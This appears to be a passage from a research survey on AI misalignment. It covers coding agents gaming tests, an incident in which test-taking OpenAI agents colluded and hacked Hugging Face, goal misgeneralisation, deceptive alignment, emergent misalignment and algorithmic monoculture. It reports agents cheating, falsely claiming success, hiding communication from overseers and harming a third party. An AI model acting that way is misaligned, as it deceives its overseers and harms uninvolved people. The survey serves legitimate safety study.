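Other tests give much higher rates. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in small machine-learning tasks, and seven leading agents cheated in 57.1% of runs. Prompts about validity lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results that they had identified as invalid. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. Rogero reports that the model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A benchmark score earned this way is weak evidence that the agent could have written the fix itself, although a programmer at work may be right to look up an existing fix.

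### Tests that the agent never sees

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared how well agents' programs did on tests the agents could see and on tests they could not. The 30 tasks ranged from writing a small program that reads data files to writing an entire operating system. For a database, the visible tests might check selecting, joining and grouping records separately, while the hidden tests combined all three. The instructions covered everything in the hidden tests, so a sound program should have passed both sets.

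The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates tended to be larger for larger programs. The gap's 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent had to write a compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run. The agent instead wrote 2,900 lines that recognised the test inputs and returned stored answers.

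Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap between visible and hidden test results as reward hacking, which seems too broad. An agent that writes each part of a database in good faith but can't make the parts work together will also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. Either way, the visible score misleads the developer, but only the compiler is clearly an example of cheating.

### Real coding sessions

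Benchmarks might trigger cheating because they look like tests, so the research group Transluce searched transcripts of real coding sessions for agents that lied about completing a task or weakened the checks on their work. Rogero reports that Transluce found high rates of both, and that nearly 2% of the transcripts contained cases that were flagrant or had serious consequences. The behaviour is evidently not confined to benchmarks. But an agent that falsely claims success may be mistaken about whether its code works rather than lying, and the transcript does not always show which.

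### How training strengthens a successful cheat

Coding agents learn partly by reinforcement learning, and automated tests, not human raters, score their attempts. If a cheat passes the tests, training reinforces it just as it would good code.

Suppose an agent cheats in 1% of its attempts and always passes when it does, while honest work passes 30% of the time. Each round of training makes the agent's next attempts resemble the ones that passed. After one round, the share of cheating is

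0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.3) = 3.3%

Cheating reaches 81% after five rounds, but it would reach only 1.7% if honest work passed 90% of the time. Training therefore favours cheating most when the task is too hard for the agent. In practice, honest work would also improve with training, which would slow the rise in cheating.

Developers have seen this kind of cheating during training. Many training tasks come from public software projects, and some accidentally included the project's later history, which contained the official fix. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) counted attempts by the model Qwen3-32B to look up that history while it was being trained on such tasks, and found that the model tended to earn its rewards by finding the fix.

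Alibaba's Qwen team built a blocker to keep agents from fetching such fixes. According to the team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), many new ways of cheating still emerged late in reinforcement learning. The team also compared test scores during training with and without a blocker. Rogero cites this comparison as evidence that training reinforces successful cheating. The comparison is consistent with that claim, but scores alone can't show how often an agent cheated, because they count honest and dishonest passes together.

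Thaman also found more cheating in a model trained with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and first learned from the same text, but DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly from example answers and DeepSeek-R1-Zero from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 cheated in 0.6% of runs and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. Because all of their later training differed, Thaman does not claim to have isolated the effect of reinforcement learning.

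None of this shows whether a model learns particular tricks or learns to aim at the score in general. A joint experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which Rogero also describes, comes closer to answering this. The researchers trained versions of o3 on statements about what users wanted and what the grading program preferred, then gave them cases where the two conflicted. The models strongly favoured what the grader preferred, and increasingly so as training went on.

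### Do more capable models cheat more?

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Cursor also found more cheating in more capable models, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models. In Thaman's tests, the two models that completed the most tasks were Claude Opus 4.5, which never cheated on the standard versions, and o3, which had the second-highest rate of cheating.

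The studies disagree partly because they count different things. On an impossible task, greater skill can't help an agent pass honestly, but it can help the agent find a way to cheat. When a study compares scores on visible and hidden tests, greater skill can instead make an agent appear to cheat less. Suppose two agents never cheat and both pass every visible test, but the weaker one passes 60% of the hidden tests and the stronger one 90%. *SpecBench* would give them reward-hacking gaps of 40 and 10 points.

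Skill also affects how much an agent gains by cheating, since a model has little to gain on a task it can solve easily. It may gain a lot on a harder task, as Thaman's harder versions suggest. A more capable model could therefore cheat less on any given task but as often as before overall, if people give it harder work.

Developers also train their models differently, and no study has varied capability while holding everything else fixed. The results are therefore better evidence about particular models and tasks than about the effect of capability.

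### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents taking a test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

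OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its agents could exploit security flaws. Each agent had to obtain a secret string of characters from a target program using one particular flaw. This is impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the targets, which the benchmark's creators had not intended. To measure the agents' ability, OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

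OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack, which began on 11 July and gave them access to private records and code. Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI says it never intended to release, and nearly all the others were GPT-5.6 Sol.

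The agents seemed to be pursuing a passing score. They soon worked out how to get the secret strings without using the intended flaws, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for it. OpenAI ran no such check, so an agent could have got a perfect score by submitting its string. Instead, the agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the nonexistent check. They attacked Hugging Face to find out how the scorer worked, which METR thinks mattered more to them than finding legitimate solutions.

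Many agents recognised that the attack was unrelated to their assignment. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one that reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only a few considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

### What the agents' motives may have been

The attack shows that trying to pass a test can lead agents to harm people who have nothing to do with it. It is weaker evidence that each agent wanted a high score for itself, because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Several of those agents believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they had little to lose, but their behaviour still fits a wish to help other agents better than a wish to raise their own score. An OpenAI researcher told METR that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases.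 The agents may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

The 700 agents did not decide independently. Most were copies of the same model and read each other's messages. More than 90% of those already active in the group soon joined in. Researchers would need to run similar agents separately to find out how many would attack an outside company on their own.

METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Rogero concludes that training reinforced this kind of cooperation. That is plausible if cooperating raised the agents' scores, but METR did not test this. According to The Decoder, METR has called for deeper inquiries into questions such as whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct.

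The account of the agents' reasoning is also weaker because the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts, which numbered about 1,300 and were mostly extremely long. The model made errors and often adopted the agents' point of view, and copies of it had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no deliberate deception but is not confident that it would have noticed it.

### What better tests can prevent

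Secure tests prevent much of the cheating that researchers have measured. When Thaman protected the scoring files, restricted access to other files and checked each step, the share of runs with cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents still completed about as many tasks (82.8%, down from 83.2%). *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a newer benchmark, treats the agent's code as potentially hostile. It runs the code without access to the expected answers and gives no credit if the code keeps tests from running.

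Zhong and colleagues cut successful cheating to nearly zero by hiding the tests, but the agents then did worse on ordinary tasks. Letting the agents read the tests but not edit them restored their performance, though they could still write code that works only on the tested cases.

Securing a test also doesn't change the agent's tendencies. An agent that can't reach the answers in one environment may look for them in the next. On ExploitGym, some agents looked for them on another company's servers. After improving its blocker, the Qwen team inspected transcripts by hand and reported that it had effectively eliminated cheating. That is encouraging for the environments the team checked, but people may not recognise a new kind of cheating.

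### What changes in training can do

If training can strengthen cheating, it should also be able to weaken it. The obvious method is to have a monitor read each attempt and withhold the reward when it detects a cheat. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), another Qwen report, lists behaviour to watch for, such as searching the web for the official fix or altering the test settings. According to Rogero's summary, the report found that penalising this behaviour reduces cheating but does not eliminate it.

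The remaining cheats may be harder to detect. Suppose honest work earns the reward 30% of the time, and the monitor catches 90% of crude cheats but only 50% of subtle ones. Crude cheats then earn the reward 10% of the time and subtle ones 50%, more often than honest work. Training therefore replaces crude cheats with subtle ones, and the monitor catches a smaller share of cheats. These detection rates are plausible. Zhong and colleagues found that language models caught 86% to 89% of cheats on short puzzles but only 42% to 65% on larger software tasks.

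METR cites evidence that strong training against a monitor can have this effect, and recommends using the monitor to find loopholes and then closing them. In the example, once the loophole is closed, even a subtle cheat gets no reward, so training can reinforce only honest work. But developers have to find the loophole first, and they may have to keep finding new ones as models improve.

The low rates in some Claude models suggest that training can also make a model less inclined to cheat when it has the chance, but this improvement has not carried over reliably to new models and tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on Thaman's standard tasks, but the next version, Opus 4.6, tried to cheat in most of its attempts at MirrorCode. Because the tests differ, these results don't show that the newer model is worse. Still, a developer can't take the absence of cheating on one benchmark as evidence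 that a model will behave well on another.

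## Can a trained model acquire goals its objective did not specify?

An agent that edits its tests exploits a fault in the objective. But a model could learn an unintended goal even if the objective had no faults, because training scores only the model's behavior, and models with different goals can behave the same way in training. For example, if the coin is always at the right-hand end of a game level during training, an agent that learns to get the coin and one that learns to go right earn the same reward. They behave differently only when the coin is somewhere else.

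### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points, so the objective is exactly what the designers intend. A program generates the levels so that the agent can't memorise a route. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers placed it at random in spots the agent could reach.

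The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Unlike reward hacking, this behaviour lowered the agent's score.

*CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent in the same way and found that it got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The coin often lies on the way to the end, so an agent can get it without seeking it, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

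More varied training largely solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels made the agent far more likely to go for it, and that more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coins were spread over only the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent still coped with coins anywhere. Variation was less effective in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent trained to find cheese near the upper right corner kept using the location as a guide until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large.

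"Go right" and "go to the wall" fit the CoinRun training levels equally well, so either could be what the agent learned. To test this, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there, which favours "go right". But a second component of the agent, which predicted future reward, gave its highest predictions next to the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The two components had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.

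An agent can learn to pursue a proxy even if it does not match the objective perfectly in training. In another game, the agent earned points only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest that pursuing keys is easier to learn because the agent encounters keys more often than rewards. Simplicity bias may also favour some proxies.

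### Why models fall short of their objectives

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that trained models do not in general satisfy their training objective, even when the objective is right. They start from a standard formula, which compares a trained model's loss with that of the best possible model on all the cases it could meet in use:

excess loss = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

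Approximation error arises because the architecture cannot represent the best possible model exactly, estimation error because the training data are a limited and often unrepresentative sample, and optimisation error because training stops before it finds the best parameters. Maier and colleagues conclude that the excess loss is practically never zero, because removing all three errors would take an unlimited model, perfect data and unlimited computing power.

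The CoinRun agent's failure is mostly estimation error. The agent already did well on the training levels, so searching longer for better parameters would not have taught it about coins in other places.

The conclusion is hard to dispute, but it leaves mostly open what a model does instead of satisfying its objective. A classifier that mislabels one photograph in a hundred falls short of its objective without pursuing another goal. Maier and colleagues argue that developers cannot tell in advance which shortfalls will become serious failures under strong optimisation. That is a reason for caution, but experiments are needed to show whether a shortfall resembles a rival goal.

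### Models that search for themselves

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, explain how such a rival goal could arise. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in but isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search for anything. Training is an optimiser, because it searches for parameters that do well on the training objective.

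The network that training produces could also be an optimiser, for example if it compares routes through a maze and picks the best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser. No programmer writes its internal objective, which is one that happened to work in training. They use *inner alignment* for the task of making this objective match the training objective, and *outer alignment* for the task of making the training objective match what the designers want.

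Suppose training rewards a network for reaching doors, and every door in the training mazes is red. The network might learn to search for doors or for red things. If it later encounters blue doors and other red objects, a network that learned to search for red things will competently plan a route to a red object instead of a door.

Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favour proxies in many cases, because a proxy can be simpler to represent and quicker to use. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but gave them a dislike of pain. A child who cared only about reproduction would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of having children twenty years later. (They offer this only as an analogy.)

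More training would normally correct a wrong goal that lowers the score. Hubinger and colleagues describe an exception, which they call *deceptive alignment*. Imagine a robot that will make five runs on a grid, the first two of them in training. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B on as many runs as possible. If it goes to B during training, its goal will be changed to A for good. Heading straight for B would therefore get it there only once, while going to A twice and then switching would get it there three times. The robot does best by its own goal if it behaves perfectly in training.

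This requires the model to have a goal that extends beyond the current round of training, to have some idea of what training selects for, and to expect the threat of correction to end.

Hubinger and colleagues present deceptive alignment as hypothetical, and the CoinRun experiments do not demonstrate it. Langosco and colleagues say the experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisers either, since an agent can learn to go right without searching through plans. The closest evidence on whether training would remove deception comes from models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Conditional misalignment* that this behaviour survived later safety training under some conditions. Experiments on such models cannot show that ordinary training would create the behaviour.

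### From insecure code to broad misconduct

Language models have also learned unintended behavior that hardly anyone would predict from the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that had a security flaw, without any warning about it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly. It sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), about 20% of GPT-4o's answers and about 50% of the newer GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned.

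Dubiński and colleagues describe two comparisons that help identify the cause. One group of models learned from secure code written for the same requests. Another learned from the same insecure code, but the requests gave a legitimate purpose for it, such as a class on computer security. Neither group showed broad misconduct in the original tests. The flawed code was therefore not enough by itself to cause the misconduct, and the apparent reason for writing it mattered.

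Other teams have produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice and examples of reward hacking, according to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026). It also cites Minder and colleagues, who argue that training on such narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, which includes a great deal of harmless material.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues in November 2025, partly answers this. Its models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning in a setting much closer to the one Anthropic uses for its products, and then went on to deception and sabotage. Dubiński and colleagues report that when the team added safety training based on human feedback, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats, misconduct disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on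 some tests where the model acted as an agent. This resembles CoinRun in that the correction worked in the conditions the training covered and much less well outside them.

### Asking for the misconduct in training

If the apparent reason for bad behaviour matters, a developer might limit the damage by supplying a harmless reason. Inoculation prompting does this by adding to the training examples an instruction that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour. The developer removes the instruction before people use the model.

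Two papers titled *Inoculation Prompting* introduced the method in October 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried it on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers learned both habits. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English after training but still often used capitals.

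The team then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure code examples. This greatly reduced broad misconduct, although the models still wrote insecure code. A more specific instruction, that the model's code often has subtle errors, also worked. A placebo with similar wording but no mention of errors did not work, so the effect depends on what the instruction describes.

Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the examples less surprising. Suppose a model gives an insecure answer a probability of 1% under normal instructions but 50% when told to be malicious. The instruction then cuts the loss on that answer from 4.6 to 0.69. Training with the instruction is therefore less likely to change how the model behaves in general.

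In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used the method against reward hacking. They trained a small model on programs that passed one visible test and failed on other inputs. Training with an instruction to write exactly such programs made the model hack less and solve more problems correctly than training without it. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model did better than before training, although every training example was a hack. Unrelated instructions, such as not to use a particular programming language, worked much less well.

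The method can be sensitive to small changes in wording. In a test on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions which brought out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to protect better against it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. Developers can use this pattern to choose an instruction, but that approach failed for a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions.

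In the more realistic experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, inoculation reduced misconduct by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started to use it when training Claude. The result also suggests that whether cheating leads to broad misconduct depends on the circumstances, since otherwise an instruction permitting the cheating should have made little difference.

### Misconduct that needs a cue

Dubiński and colleagues found in April 2026 that inoculation and two other remedies can leave misconduct in place but confine it to particular contexts.

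Another remedy is to dilute the bad examples with good ones. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers in ordinary conversation, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. The effect was larger with insecure code. After training on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test, but 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer in a format that resembled code.

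Training on good examples afterwards worked better. A GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary chats gave misaligned answers about 0.1% of the time in the standard test and 0.41% of the time with the code format. The second rate is about four times the first, but both are very low.

Some stranger cues still triggered misbehavior after inoculation. GPT-4.1 models inoculated with the "malicious, evil" instruction misbehaved again when given the harmless instruction "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same instruction did not make the original model or one trained on secure code misbehave.

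In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format. When asked for its name in that format, a model trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. A model inoculated with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never did so when given no instruction. But the rate approached 100% when the researchers restored the instruction, and it was also substantial with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A developer who did not know the training data would have little chance of guessing which instructions trigger the behavior.

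These experiments mostly trained models on text that another model had written, without any reasoning. Inoculation left less misconduct when the conditions were closer to those of MacDiarmid and colleagues. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, then tested it on unrelated questions with the inoculation instruction restored. It gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after learning from another model's answers and 11.6% after learning from its own. Including the reasoning behind each answer also reduced the remaining misconduct in a DeepSeek model. Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, so they cannot say how much misconduct remains in models like Claude.

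### Did o3 come to favour its grader?

Apollo Research and OpenAI designed the joint experiment mentioned earlier to measure how much a model tailors its behavior to whatever graders reward. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does this behaves just like an obedient one, so observation alone can't distinguish them. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about its grader.

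*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents described a grading program that rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both sets described only the preferences, so the copies had no examples of misbehaving models to imitate.

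Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, in a task it could complete only with that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The documents made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late. A test in which the model could falsify official reports showed the same pattern.

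Later versions might just have absorbed the documents better. To check this, Højmark and colleagues paired the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional EU law so that the two in each pair conflicted over a harmless coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions favoured the grader's style more strongly on average. In pairs without the grader, the effect of the documents changed comparatively little.

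The researchers also tried the method on another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, and on a copy that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, switching the grader's preference changed the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points and the cheating copy's by 86. The documents never mentioned the tricks the copy had learned, so it had apparently learned something broader.

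This is good evidence that reinforcement learning made o3 more responsive to its beliefs about the grader. But it comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the increase was smaller on some sets of tasks than on others. Training on the documents could also have changed the copies in ways the researchers did not measure.

The late version of o3 could use information about what its training rewards, which is relevant to one of the three requirements for deceptive alignment. The results do not show that it had a goal extending beyond training. Højmark and colleagues say their measure cannot distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal.

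### Goals or personas?

Emergent misalignment may not involve new goals. A language model learns from text about many kinds of people, including villains, and can imitate them. Training on insecure code might only make it more likely to answer as a character who would write such code.

Researchers have found patterns of activity inside models that fit this account. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after harmful training and found several patterns linked to misaligned characters. The pattern they call a toxic persona controlled the misconduct most strongly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) located such patterns in a model before any harmful training. Blocking them during harmful training cut broad misconduct from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model, with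 no harmful training, produced misconduct in up to 45.4% of answers.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched for the origin of similar patterns in a million web documents of the kind that models learn from. The closest matches included stories about villains and domination.

The persona account also explains why the misconduct is so varied. Praising a dictator, recommending a crime and giving bad medical advice serve no obvious common purpose, but a villain might do all of them. The account also fits the cues that Dubiński and colleagues found, since a reference to fishing can call up an association but gives a model no new reason to pursue a goal. Tan and colleagues even produced some broad misconduct by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, though nothing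 in those examples rewards harm.

The CoinRun agent's behavior has an even simpler possible explanation. The agent may go right out of habit, pressing a button in response to what is on the screen without representing any outcome.

The o3 results are harder to explain as a persona drawn from stories, because the model adjusted its behaviour to new information about what the grader rewarded. A learned habit of pleasing graders could still produce these results without any plan that extends beyond the task. Both accounts can also be true, since a model playing a villain might plan towards the villain's ends for as long as the role lasts, and could do real damage in that time.

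Several experiments could help distinguish a lasting goal from a habit or a role. If researchers block a model's usual way of reaching an outcome, a model with a goal should look for another way, while a model acting from habit should fail. A lasting goal should also persist when changes of topic and format remove the cues for a role. The method of Højmark and colleagues could test for deceptive alignment by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about whether training can still change them. If the copy that believes it is safe from correction departs from its instructions to pursue the same end in many unrelated tasks, that would be strong evidence of a hidden goal.

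Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal workings, so researchers cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a model is one. They would have to find a representation inside the model of the outcome it is optimising for, and show that changing this representation redirects the model's plans. Tests that use invented documents to shape a model's beliefs may also become less reliable as models improve, because a model that recognises the documents as invented could hide how it would otherwise have acted.

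## How does one design flaw cause harm on a large scale?

A triage model that underrates the urgency of heart attacks does limited harm if only one hospital uses it. The harm grows if thousands of hospitals use copies of the model, or if different models make the same mistake. It also grows if the models act quickly and without anyone's approval, if nobody notices the errors, or if patients cannot challenge them.

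### Five employers and one model

Suppose five employers each have a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good candidate. If their errors are independent, all five reject the candidate once in 100,000 cases (0.1⁵). If all five rely on the same model, and it gives the candidate the same score each time, they all do so once in ten cases.

If 100,000 good candidates each apply to five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them, there will be about 50,000 wrong rejections whether the employers share a model or make independent errors. With a shared model, all five employers reject the same 10,000 people. With independent errors, the rejections are spread over about 41,000 people, four-fifths of whom are rejected by only one employer. An auditor who checked each employer separately would find a 10% error rate in both cases and miss the difference.

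Researchers call this reliance on the same or similar algorithms *algorithmic monoculture*. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each employer and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. Employers that all use the same ranking lose the chance to find good people whom the others overlooked.

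*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects that rejection by one firm need not mean rejection by all. Suppose five firms share a ranking and take turns to hire one person each. The first two firms pass over the candidate ranked third, but the third firm hires that person. Five people find work, the same number as if the firms had judged independently. Peng and Garg even argue that applicants can gain on average from a shared ranking, because those with several offers can choose among them.

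This objection is sound when firms keep going down the list until they fill their places. It is weaker when software applies a fixed pass mark before anyone looks at the applications, because a candidate below the mark stays below it at every firm.

### What happened to real applicants

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied almost 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to tell the employer's current staff from random people in the pymetrics database, and the model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. On average, the models did not recommend 42% of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those further.

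Most employers did not share a model, but the models drew on many of the same games, and applicants could play only once every 330 days. One bad session could therefore count against an applicant at several employers for most of a year.

Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently turned down 42% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, which is also more than independent decisions would produce.

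This does not prove that the models were wrong. Ten careful recruiters working independently might also reject someone poorly suited to all ten jobs. Bommasani and colleagues try to address this with data from an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. Rejection by every firm was about as common as it would be if the firms had decided independently. But Kline and colleagues had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, which removes most of the differences that would lead separate recruiters to agree. A better comparison would follow real applicants whom several employers had assessed without using the same vendor.

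The team also had pymetrics score 939 past applicants with 495 of its models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant. But when the models were drawn from those that people with similar applications had faced, applicants had to try 25 before the share with no recommendation fell below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent, so sharing a vendor made it harder to escape a run of rejections.

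### Different models, similar mistakes

Having each employer choose a different model would help less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

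Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. Accurate models' mistakes were also more alike, even when the models came from different companies. As models improve, they may make fewer errors but share more of those that remain.

Some of this agreement may come from the test rather than from anything the models share. If a question has one tempting wrong answer, two unrelated models may both pick it. If the answer key is wrong, two models that are right will appear to share an error. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that estimated monoculture can almost disappear when researchers change their definition of independence or the models and questions they include. These choices affect whether models appear to agree more than they should, but a candidate whom several models wrongly reject suffers the same harm whatever made them agree.

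Kim and colleagues also simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If all employers share one model, 75% of applicants get no interview, however many employers there are. If 20 employers picked applicants independently at random, only 0.3% would get none (0.75²⁰). When 20 employers each used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, far fewer than with one shared model but far more than with independent choices. Part of that 20% may be justified, because some applicants were a poor match for the job and random choice ignores merit.

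Running more copies of one model adds very little independent judgement. A standard formula says that n forecasters whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of about 0.68 between runs of the same model, so ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Even a million copies would be worth less than 1.5, because the formula never exceeds 1/ρ. In the study, a market of ten agents using one model got 67.6% of forecasts right, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. That difference is within the margin of error, but there is no sign that the extra agents helped.

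### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Speed can do as much damage as copying. On 1 August 2012 the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in updating its trading software. The case involved no machine learning, only ordinary code that followed fixed instructions. The fullest account is an order by the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). (Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC announced a payment of $12 million.)

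Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. Knight's servers still held Power Peg, a function the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop it once an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's on-off signal. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When customers' orders arrived on 1 August with the signal switched on, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market with nothing to stop it.

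In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second, and built up unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion. Other investors were affected too. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent the firm's staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but they were not designed as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position growing in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit was not connected to the software that sent the orders. While trading continued, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

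### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, harm from a government system accumulated over years. The state pays part of the cost of childcare for about 583,000 households. The benefits office, part of the tax authority, pays parents in advance based on what they report, checks some claims, and reclaims any overpayment.

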